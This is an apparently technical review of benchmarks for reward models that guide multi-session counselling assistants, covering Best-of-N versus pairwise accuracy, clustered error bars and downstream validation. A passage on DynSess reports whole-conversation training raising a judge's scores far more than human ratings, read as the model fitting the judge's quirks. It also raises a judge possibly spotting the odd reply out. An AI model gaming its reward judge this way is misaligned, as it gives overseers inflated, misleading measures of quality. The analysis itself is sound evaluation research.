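| internlm2-20b-reward | Scalar | 81.2% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Judge | 78.0% | 36.9% | 52.3% | 73.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 73.1% | 28.5% | 45.1% | 45.6% |
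| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | Judge | 65.1% | 18.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% |

The shared-error prediction is within about two points of the observed score for all nine scalar models. All seven judges score above it, most by one to five points. The formula is a simplification, since real scores needn't follow a normal curve and some prompts are harder than others, so some of the close agreement may be luck. Even so, if a scalar model scores 86% on pairs and 67% on lists of five, both scores probably reflect the same ability, and there is little reason to read the gap between them as a separate weakness.

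The lower score still indicates how a model would perform in use. Someone who used the top scalar model to choose among five replies like PRMB's would get a faulty one about a third of the time.

### Why DeepSeek is different

DeepSeek's 73.4% is 21 points above the shared-error prediction. If the pairwise and Best-of-N tests had used the same comparisons, its Best-of-N score couldn't exceed its pairwise accuracy of 78.0%, because a reward model can't rank the winning response above all four losers more often than it ranks it above an average one. To come within five points of that limit, DeepSeek would have to make nearly all its errors on the same prompts.

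The pairwise and Best-of-N tests used different comparisons. PRMB has 6,948 pairs and 6,945 Best-of-N items, with separate prompts and different rejected replies. Zhou and colleagues describe discarding trivially poor rejected replies when they built the pairs but don't mention doing so for the Best-of-N lists, so the lists may contain rejected replies that are easier to identify. But all sixteen models were tested on the same items, and easier rejected replies should have raised the scalar models' scores above their predictions too. The difference in items can't explain most of DeepSeek's result unless those items suited DeepSeek in particular.

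Direct selection is a more promising explanation for DeepSeek's larger gain. A scalar model scores each reply alone, but PRMB's judges see all five together and choose once. Comparing replies can make a subtle fault easier to recognise. It can also reveal an irrelevant clue, because the four replies written by language models may resemble each other more than they resemble the counsellor's, so a judge could find the winner by picking the odd one out. The other judges also saw all five replies but gained much less, so DeepSeek would have to be unusually good at using the comparison, whether to spot faults or to pick the odd one out.

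A tester could check this by splitting each of DeepSeek's Best-of-N items into four pairs and running every pair in both orders. If DeepSeek's pairwise accuracy on these items were well above 78%, the items would be easier for it. If its accuracy stayed near 78% and it picked the winner over all four losers much less than 73% of the time, seeing the whole list must have helped. The tester could then check for the odd-one-out clue by replacing the counsellor's reply with a good reply from one of the same language models.

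The way judges compare replies may also explain why the two benchmarks disagree. On RMB, judges' scores fell more than those of scalar models, by 19.1 points versus 16.7 for helpfulness and 22.2 versus 15.8 for harmlessness. RMB's judges compared the winner with each loser in a separate prompt, so each comparison could introduce a separate mistake, whereas PRMB's judges made a single choice.

### Reasons to keep the harder test

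RMB recommends Best-of-N tests partly because they separate models better. For helpfulness, the standard deviation of model scores was 0.121 on Best-of-N items and 0.076 on pairs; for harmlessness, it was 0.132 and 0.069. The shared-error formula also predicts a wider spread. Under that formula, a gain from 78.0% to 86.5% on pairs corresponds to a gain from 52.3% to 67.0% on lists of five, which is about 1.7 times as large. Random error is only about 1.3 times as large at these levels of accuracy, so the harder test distinguishes models somewhat better with the same number of items.

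Wrong labels may do more damage, however. The practitioners' majority judgment agreed with 96% of the labels on PRMB's pairs, but Zhou and colleagues report no such check for the Best-of-N lists. If each of the four losers independently had a 4% chance of being better than the counsellor's reply, that reply would be the best of the five 85% of the time. If the wrong labels instead came from a few weak counsellor replies, the figure would stay near 96%. The best possible score on PRMB's lists is therefore probably between 85% and 96%, well above any model's result.

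### Results by session and by kind of reply

The top scalar model improved to 81.2% in late sessions, but its overall average was 76.7%, so it can't have stayed near 81% for most of the treatment. Other models changed less consistently. The Best-of-N accuracy of gpt-4o-mini was 62.3% in session one and between 58.9% and 68.5% in sessions four to six. At least one later session was therefore better than the first, although Zhou and colleagues describe the model as declining in later sessions.

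Their claim that scalar models beat judges in every session can't be true of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had trailed both Skywork models in the comparison in all six sessions, its overall accuracy would be lower than theirs, but it is higher.

For consistency, the results by type of counselling work may be more revealing than the results by session. Six leading models averaged about 65 to 66% on weekly review, which depends heavily on earlier sessions, compared with more than 76% on homework and behavioural techniques. This gap could mean that reward models have trouble using the history, but the models did equally badly at setting an agenda and defining the aims of therapy, which often happen before there is much history to use. The weekly review scores also come from only 231 pairs and 180 lists.

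### Results by fault

The same six models were better at detecting misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging the client, than at detecting negative effects of the treatment, such as loss of hope. Their pairwise accuracy averaged 85.8% on the first cluster of faults and 79.4% on the second. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models detect obvious errors more readily than harm that accumulates. That is plausible, but the second score could also be lower because such harm is hard to fit into a single reply.

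The Best-of-N results by fault are too muddled to add much. The largest fall in accuracy, 20.9 points, is for therapists' misbehaviour according to the text, but for the negative effects of treatment according to a figure caption. The text fits the reported numbers better. If Best-of-N accuracy was 65 to 68% in every cluster, as Zhou and colleagues state, the fall for negative effects was at most about 14 points. A list with four losers can also contain four different faults, so it isn't obvious which cluster its result should count towards.

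### Changing the judge's prompt

Zhou and colleagues tried four changes to the prompts of three judges. They added two worked examples, supplied retrieved material about CBT, had the judge criticise and revise its own verdict, or asked it to reason step by step. Best-of-N accuracy changed as follows:

| Prompt | gpt-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 55.8% | 40.0% |
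| Two worked examples | 60.0% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
| Retrieved CBT material | 65.8% | 60.3% | 48.1% |
| Self-criticism and revision | 62.9% | 54.8% | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 57.8% | 50.5% | 25.4% |

Only retrieval helped all three judges, and it also raised their pairwise accuracy by 1.8 to 4.4 points. But the retrieved text was general knowledge about CBT, not passages from the client's earlier sessions. It could help a judge recognise poor technique, but not recover Ines's request about scripts if the summary had left it out.

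Step-by-step reasoning lowered Best-of-N accuracy for all three models. With self-criticism, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 48.0% on pairs and 20.7% on lists, close to the chance rates of 50% and 20%. These scores look more like the result of guessing, or of a mixture of good and unreadable answers, than of the cause Zhou and colleagues suggest, which is that extra reasoning amplifies a model's initial errors. If that were the only cause, the model would still do better than chance on the items it had initially judged correctly.

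Step-by-step reasoning may not always make judges worse. On RMB, it made little difference to larger judges and substantially improved one with 8 billion parameters. PRMB's result is also weak evidence about what would help a current judge, because all three judges in its experiment date from 2024 and many newer models already reason before answering.

### Counting cases instead of prompts

PRMB's 13,893 prompts come from only 118 cases, each of which supplies about 59 Best-of-N items. Prompts from one case are not independent, because they share a client, a counsellor and much of their history, and a mistake in the long-term summary can carry over into every later prompt. If a reward model gives low scores to one counsellor's terse style, it may reject the winner dozens of times for the same reason, and those errors are evidence about only that counsellor.

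The usual standard error for an accuracy p on n items is √(p × (1 − p) / n). For 67.0% on 6,945 items, this is 0.56 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.1 points. This margin is probably too small, because the formula assumes that the items are independent and they may not be.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With s_ic for the score on item i of case c (1 if correct, 0 if not) and s̄ for the overall accuracy, the formula is:

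SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ Σ Σ (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ), summed over cases c and over all pairs of different items i and j within a case

The added term is positive when items from the same case tend to be right or wrong together. If their results are unrelated, the term is close to zero and the standard error is close to the usual one. If every item in a case always had the same result, each case would count as a single observation.

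In practice, a tester can compute almost the same number by hand:

1. For each case, multiply its number of items by the overall accuracy to get the expected number of correct answers.
2. Subtract this from the actual number correct.
3. Square the differences, add them up over all cases, and take the square root.
4. Divide by the total number of items.

Suppose a small test has four cases of 50 items each, and a reward model gets 45, 40, 30 and 25 right. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the expected number correct is 35 per case, and the differences from it are 10, 5, −5 and −10. Their squares add up to 250, whose square root is 15.8. Dividing by 200 items gives a standard error of 7.9 points, compared with 3.2 from the usual formula. Four cases are far too few for a trustworthy margin, but the steps are the same for 118 cases.

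How much this matters for PRMB depends on how strongly results within a case are correlated, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. If each case has m items and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, Miller's formula multiplies the usual standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ). For the top scalar model's Best-of-N score, this gives:

| Correlation within a case | 95% margin around 67.0% |
|---|---|
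| 0 | ±1.1 points |
| 0.05 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.10 | ±2.9 points |
| 1 | ±8.5 points |

Each item shares its case with 58 others, so a correlation as low as 0.05 within cases doubles the margin. The effect of clustering varies widely across real benchmarks. Miller found that it multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

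### Comparing two reward models

To compare two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each item and computing the clustered standard error of those differences. This is better than comparing the margins around each score, because both models face the same items and often score poorly on the same ones. If both models fail on a strange case, the failures cancel out and don't add to the uncertainty.

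The top two models on PRMB are 1.0 points apart overall. If we treat all items as independent and ignore the pairing, the margin of error is about ±1.0 point, so the lead is already borderline. Accounting for clustering would widen the margin, while accounting for pairing would probably narrow it. Determining which effect is larger would require the result for every item, not just the published averages.

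Resampling is another way to get the margin. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that can resample whole clusters. For PRMB, it would draw 118 cases at random, allowing repeats, keep every item from each case drawn, and recompute the difference between the two models. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Drawing single prompts instead would break up the cases and make the interval too narrow.

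With 120 possible pairs among PRMB's sixteen models, some differences will also look significant by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant. Pairing the results by question might have confirmed more of the gaps, but he had only the overall accuracies. On PRMB, six of the fifteen gaps between adjacent models are smaller than one point.

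Clustered formulas can also give intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. In simulations with up to 100 items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that 95% intervals contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, even after correcting for clusters. This should be a modest problem for PRMB's overall scores, which cover 118 cases, but a bigger one for results on a small subset, such as cases from real counsellors only.

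For such subsets, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy, scattered around an overall accuracy, and estimates both the overall accuracy and the amount of scatter from the data. If a reward model did well with some clients and badly with others, the interval would widen to reflect how much the next client's case might differ.

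## Whether benchmark scores predict better conversations

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Someone choosing a reward model for Ines's assistant needs to know whether a benchmark measures consistency over time, and whether a reward model that scores high on it leads to better conversations. A benchmark could measure memory of earlier sessions well but predict training results badly, because training also depends on other things. Another could predict good conversations because it measures general counselling skill, even if none of its items require memory.

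### Taking the history away

A tester can check whether a benchmark measures consistency over time by running it again without the earlier sessions. In PRMB, this means removing only the long-term summary. If accuracy stays the same, the model's score doesn't reflect memory of those sessions.

The size of the fall indicates how many items need the history. Suppose a share q of the preference pairs can only be decided from earlier sessions, and a reward model gets a share p of those right when it has the history. Without it, the model has to guess, so its overall accuracy falls by:

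q × (p − 0.5)

About 24% of PRMB's faults belong to categories that could involve earlier sessions. If every pair with such a fault needed those sessions, and the top scalar model got 86.5% of these pairs right, removing the history would reduce it to guessing on them (50%) and lower its overall accuracy by 0.24 × 36.5, or about 8.8 points. A drop of only one point would suggest that fewer than 3% of all pairs needed the history.

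A small fall could also mean that the reward model doesn't use the history even when it matters. Such a model's score wouldn't fall on any benchmark when the earlier sessions were removed. The tester should therefore try several reward models and also give practitioners the items with and without those sessions. If the practitioners choose equally well without them, the items don't depend on the earlier sessions.

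A large fall can mislead too. A session-six prompt with no past looks unusual, and a scalar model may score it badly for that reason alone. To check this, the tester can swap histories, giving Ines's prompt the long-term summary of another client who has reached the same session. The prompt keeps its usual form, but the contents are wrong. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

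| Own history | No earlier history | Another client's history | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 84% | 84% | The items don't need the history, or the model ignores it |
| 85% | 77% | 76% | The model uses what the history contains |
| 85% | 77% | 84% | The model needs a prompt of the usual form, but hardly uses the details |
| 85% | 84% | 70% | The model reads the history, but most items can be decided without it |

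Both tests measure the effect of the whole history. A planted contradiction tests a single detail. The tester copies a good reply and changes it to conflict with one earlier fact, then scores both replies with and without that fact in the history. For example, reply r suggests that Ines rehearse on Friday, and reply r′ suggests Saturday. History h₁ includes her remark about caring for her father at weekends, and h₀ leaves it out. The effect of the remark is:

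[s(h₁, r) − s(h₁, r′)] − [s(h₀, r) − s(h₀, r′)]

If the reward model scores Friday 1.4 points higher than the alternative with the remark and 0.2 points higher without it, the remark accounts for 1.2 points of the difference. The subtraction removes any general bias toward one day. Repeating the test with the remark in different sessions would show how far back the model can use it.

Zhou and colleagues report neither a history-removal test nor a swapped-history test in the main text of the PRMB paper. Their planted faults come from a list of bad experiences in therapy, so they don't serve as planted contradictions either. RankJudge comes closer because some of the flaws in its conversations are self-contradictions or forgotten instructions, but each occurs within one short conversation.

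### PRMB's downstream study

Zhou and colleagues tested whether PRMB's ranking predicts anything outside the benchmark. They had four small language models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, write 16 replies to each prompt in a separate counselling set. Every reward model in the study then selected the reply it scored highest from each set of 16. This method, called Best-of-N sampling, does not train the language models.

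The researchers measured the quality of the chosen replies by comparing them with a counsellor's reply using BERTScore. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. Precision P is the average similarity of these matches for the tokens in the chosen reply, and recall R is the average for the tokens in the counsellor's reply. The usual summary score is 2PR / (P + R).

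BERTScore scores paraphrases highly. If the counsellor asked Ines, "What were you afraid would happen?", "What did you fear might happen?" would score well. A reply that sensibly went back to her plan for bad weeks would score lower, because it has little in common with the counsellor's question. Candidates C and D, which differ only in who writes the opening sentence, would get almost the same score, although one of them breaks a promise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore is a surface-level metric that doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate, but they argue that it is stable enough to compare reward models.

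Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores over the four language models, ranked the reward models, and compared this ranking with those from PRMB and RewardBench 2. The rank correlation was 0.700 for PRMB (p ≈ 0.036) and 0.633 for RewardBench 2 (p ≈ 0.067). They conclude that PRMB is the more reliable predictor for this kind of dialogue.

The numbers don't support that conclusion, because the study seems to have included only nine reward models. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks, and n for the number of models, the rank correlation without ties is:

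ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

For nine models, Spearman's formula simplifies to 1 − Σd² / 120, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A Σd² of 36 gives a correlation of exactly 0.700, and 44 gives 0.633. The usual significance test for nine models gives p-values of 0.036 and 0.067, respectively. If all sixteen models on PRMB's leaderboard had taken part, the p-value for a correlation of 0.700 would have been about 0.003. Nine of the leaderboard's models are scalar models.

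The two benchmarks' sums of squared rank differences therefore differ by 8. If two neighbours on PRMB's leaderboard swapped places, and they were four places apart in the BERTScore ranking, that swap alone could raise PRMB's sum from 36 to 44 and produce a tie. Some neighbours have scores close enough to swap by chance. For example, the scalar models internlm2-7b-reward and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B are 0.7 points apart.

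Rough 95% intervals for the correlations are 0.07 to 0.93 for PRMB and −0.05 to 0.91 for RewardBench 2. Only one of the two p-values is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but that doesn't make the difference between the benchmarks significant. Using four language models makes the BERTScore ranking steadier but doesn't add any reward models.

The comparison also favours PRMB. A reward model scores well on PRMB by preferring the counsellor's reply, and the outcome measures similarity to a counsellor's reply. If counsellors often write short replies that end in a question, a reward model that favours such replies will do well on both. RewardBench 2 contains no counsellors' replies, yet its correlation was nearly as high.

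*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that when a reward model is tested through the language model it trains, human approval often serves as both the training signal and the evaluation signal, so their failures are correlated. In PRMB's case, a preference for a counsellor-like manner could inflate both the benchmark score and the outcome.

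### Other studies of sampling

Enyu Zhou and colleagues validated RMB against more independent outcomes. They had scalar reward models each pick one reply out of five, then scored the selected replies on outside benchmarks, including MixEval, which has known correct answers, and AdvBench, which tests safety against adversarial requests. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, and its Best-of-N scores generally predicted them better than its pairwise scores did. The original RewardBench predicted them poorly. However, RMB's leaderboard has only eight scalar models, so these correlations are probably about as uncertain as PRMB's.

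In the largest study, done for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose from 16 replies to prompts from seven evaluations, covering subjects such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with its average result on these tasks. Treating the models as independent gives an interval of about 0.82 to 0.91, but the true uncertainty is larger because the researchers trained many of the models from the same few base models and datasets.

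All the replies came from a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but so many of those models' 16 replies were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. A high correlation in this experiment therefore doesn't mean that a better reward model would help a strong assistant as much.

Benchmark scores that predict results on average can still mislead in particular cases. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares scalar reward models with generative judges trained on the same data. The judges rate one reply at a time against criteria written for each prompt. On the original RewardBench, the scalar models scored higher at both sizes tested, by 86.3% to 84.3% for the 8-billion-parameter models. But when the models selected from eight replies, the judges did better in 18 of 20 comparisons, though some of the differences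 were tiny. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, had put the judges ahead, so a developer's choice would have depended on which benchmark they consulted.

These experiments show that benchmarks can help predict which single reply a reward model will choose, but none of them carried a selected reply forward into a longer conversation. To assess drift, a developer needs to know what happens after many such choices.

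### Why training is harder to predict

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model to choose among replies from a fixed language model. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the language model, so the reward model soon has to score replies unlike those it scored at the start.

The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved, and it is zero when the distribution hasn't changed. For Best-of-N sampling, it is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.84 for 16 replies. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far.

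Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared the two uses in a controlled setting. They trained ten reward models on versions of one dataset with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn played the true standard of quality while the other nine acted as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

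(quality after using the substitute − starting quality) / (quality after using the true standard − starting quality)

If the true standard would raise quality from 2.0 to 5.0 and the substitute raises it to 4.1, the result is 0.7.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.753 for Best-of-N sampling and 0.610 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, and a reward model is a poor substitute for human judgement, so the exact correlations matter less than the difference between them. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO without a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which probably made its results less predictable.

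The most informative test pairs also differed between sampling and PPO. Accuracy was most informative for sampling when the chosen reply was of middling quality and the rejected one was poor, and for PPO when the chosen reply was among the best and the rejected one was middling. This makes sense because a language model in training soon stops writing poor replies, and the reward model then has to distinguish good from very good. PRMB's pairs set a counsellor's reply against one with a deliberate fault, so accuracy on them may be a poor predictor of how a reward model would rank two replies without obvious faults.

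Wen and colleagues also compared pairwise accuracy with a test in which the reward model picks the best of five replies. The correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.666 for sampling and from 0.642 to 0.670 for PPO. These small gains weakly support the preference for Best-of-N tests in RMB.

Malik and colleagues found a bigger gap between sampling and training. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and averaged its results over nine tasks. It scored 54.1 before training. Some of the results were:

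| Reward model's base | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

RewardBench 2 identified the very bad reward models. Among the nine reasonable ones built on Tulu models and trained on similar prompts, scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the results after PPO differed by only 1.2 points. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which may have hidden some failures late in training.

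The Llama-based model had the highest benchmark score and the best sampling result of all 17 models, yet PPO with it produced almost no improvement. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the language model it trains. Other benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. PRMB's top scalar model is also one of Malik and colleagues' models, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so its lead does not guarantee that it would work well for training an assistant from another family.

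The relationship can also be negative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. The language model writes several replies and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all the rewards are nearly equal, it has little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between a reply's reward and the mean reward for that prompt.

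Suppose Ines's assistant is equally likely to write candidate A or candidate B. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both score A higher, so they have the same pairwise accuracy and would make the same choice in Best-of-N sampling. But the reward variance is 0.16 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If every training prompt looked like this one, the minimum time would be about 12 times as long with the second reward model. They also prove that training can be far slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one, although that proof uses a simplified language model. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In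 some cases, training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't usually help, because developers tend to rescale rewards before training. The reward model has to give different scores to the replies that this assistant tends to write. If the assistant wrote scripts 99% of the time, even the reward model that scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.1 would have a variance of only about 0.006, since nearly every sample would get 0.1. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model, and no ranking that ignores the language model can be right for every developer.

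Pairwise and Best-of-N tests compare replies to the same history, so they don't measure the part of the score that those replies have in common. Training a multi-session assistant on whole conversations depends on that part too.

### Training on the score of a whole conversation

In MUSIC's rollout comparison, reward models guided three turns of a conversation. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score whole role-play conversations and trains a language model on those scores. In its May 2026 experiments, the character being tested talks to a simulated user, so its early replies affect the rest of the conversation. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, then rates interactive ability, human-likeness, role consistency and contextual coherence.

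For each quality, the judge looks for listed strengths and failures, such as a voice that gradually becomes generic or a forgotten fact. The score starts from a neutral baseline b and adds a positive or negative weight w for each item found:

score = b + Σw, limited to the range 1 to 5

To validate the judge, Zhang and colleagues had three annotators hold 50-turn conversations with five language models, each playing eight characters. They then checked how often the judge and the annotators agreed on which of two models was better, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

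| Quality | Whole-conversation judge | Best earlier method | Same judge, one turn at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive ability | 83% | 53% | 20% |
| Human-likeness | 77% | 57% | 53% |
| Role consistency | 67% | 57% | 43% |
| Contextual coherence | 73% | 60% | 63% |

The last column resembles a history-removal test, but it changes how the judge reads a conversation rather than the test items. The 20% is well below chance, so turn-by-turn scores tended to rank the models in the opposite order to people. The paper says this could happen, for example, when a character ends every reply with a question, which looks engaging each time but becomes mechanical over a whole conversation. The loss was smallest for contextual coherence, which covers forgotten facts and contradictions.

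Five models form only ten pairs, so these percentages are very uncertain. Agreement was highest for conversations of about ten turns and fell slightly for longer ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the judge's scores to train Qwen3-32B in several ways. They first built 50-turn conversations in five steps. At each step, two language models each continued the conversation for ten turns, and the researchers kept the continuation the judge scored higher. DSPO then trains on pairs of ten-turn continuations with the same opening. GSRPO has the model hold eight conversations for each character and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO and GRPO are the corresponding single-turn methods. For the final test, annotators rated ten-turn continuations without knowing which model produced them.

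| Training | Judge's score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.02 | 3.22 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations the judge selected | 4.16 | 3.32 |
| The same, then DPO (single turns) | 4.17 | 3.22 |
| The same, then GRPO (single turns) | 4.30 | 3.34 |
| The same, then DSPO (ten-turn continuations) | 4.28 | 3.37 |
| The same, then GSRPO (whole conversations) | 4.46 | 3.35 |

People rated the DSPO-trained model as highly as Doubao-1.5-pro-character, the best commercial role-play model in the test, which scored 3.38 and is probably about six times as large. This is good evidence that scores for longer stretches of conversation can be useful in training. The evidence that they work better than scores for single turns is weaker, because DSPO was 0.15 points better than DPO but GSRPO was only 0.01 points better than GRPO.

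GSRPO also raised the judge's score by 0.30 points over the fine-tuned model it started from, but the human rating rose by 0.03. A developer who had only the judge's scores would have chosen GSRPO and expected a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training is more prone to fitting the judge's quirks. Annotators ranked Doubao first of the ten models, while the judge ranked it seventh. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.66, about the same as the correlations in PRMB's study.

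Some studies have no human ratings that could reveal a gap like the one in DynSess. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) trains a counselling model on simulated conversations in which GPT-3.5 plays the patient. GPT-3.5 also scores both the training conversations and the final ones. The average score rose from 3.45 to as much as 3.78 without any look-ahead, but the model may have partly learned to produce what GPT-3.5 scores highly.

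DynSess is also limited evidence about Ines's assistant because its conversations last at most 50 turns and have no gaps between sessions. In the final test, people rated only the last ten turns, so DynSess would not cover a promise broken after several weeks.

### A validation that would persuade

A convincing study would let each reward model shape full multi-session conversations and then ask people which ones turned out better. It could work like this:

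1. Score a large and varied set of reward models on PRMB, RewardBench 2 and a copy of PRMB without the long-term summaries.
2. Use each reward model for Best-of-N sampling and, separately, for reinforcement learning. Include starting assistants from several families, and an assistant whose replies are picked at random as a baseline.
3. Have every resulting assistant hold six sessions with the same set of clients, carrying its own earlier replies forward. Each client mentions a few facts and makes a few requests early on that matter later.
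4. Ask practitioners who don't know which reward model was involved to read and rate each whole history. Separately, count the broken promises.
5. Compare how well each benchmark predicts the ratings and the counts, resampling both clients and families of reward models to get the margins.

Simulated clients would make the study affordable, but people should play some of the clients over several weeks, because a simulated Ines may cheerfully accept a script and never report that it made her anxious. The raters shouldn't see a reference reply, and any judge that supplied rewards during training shouldn't also score the outcome.

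The number of reward models determines whether the study could tell two benchmarks apart. If the observed correlation were 0.70, the approximate 95% intervals would be:

| Independent reward models | Interval |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 113 | 0.59 to 0.78 |

Even with 113 models, it would be hard to distinguish 0.700 from 0.633, although comparing both benchmarks on the same models would help. Forty models would be enough to detect a large advantage.

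The human ratings would be the main expense. Testing 40 reward models with 20 clients would produce 800 histories for each way of using the models. An 18,000-token history takes about an hour to read, so rating each one three times would take 2,400 hours. Researchers could reduce this time by checking the planted facts and requests automatically in every history and having people rate only a random sample. They would then need to confirm that the automatic counts agree with what people notice.

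If the copy of PRMB without summaries predicted the practitioners' ratings as well as the full version did, PRMB would be predicting those ratings by measuring general counselling skill. If the full version predicted broken promises much better than the copy, that would be strong evidence that its items measure consistency across sessions and that this ability matters in use.
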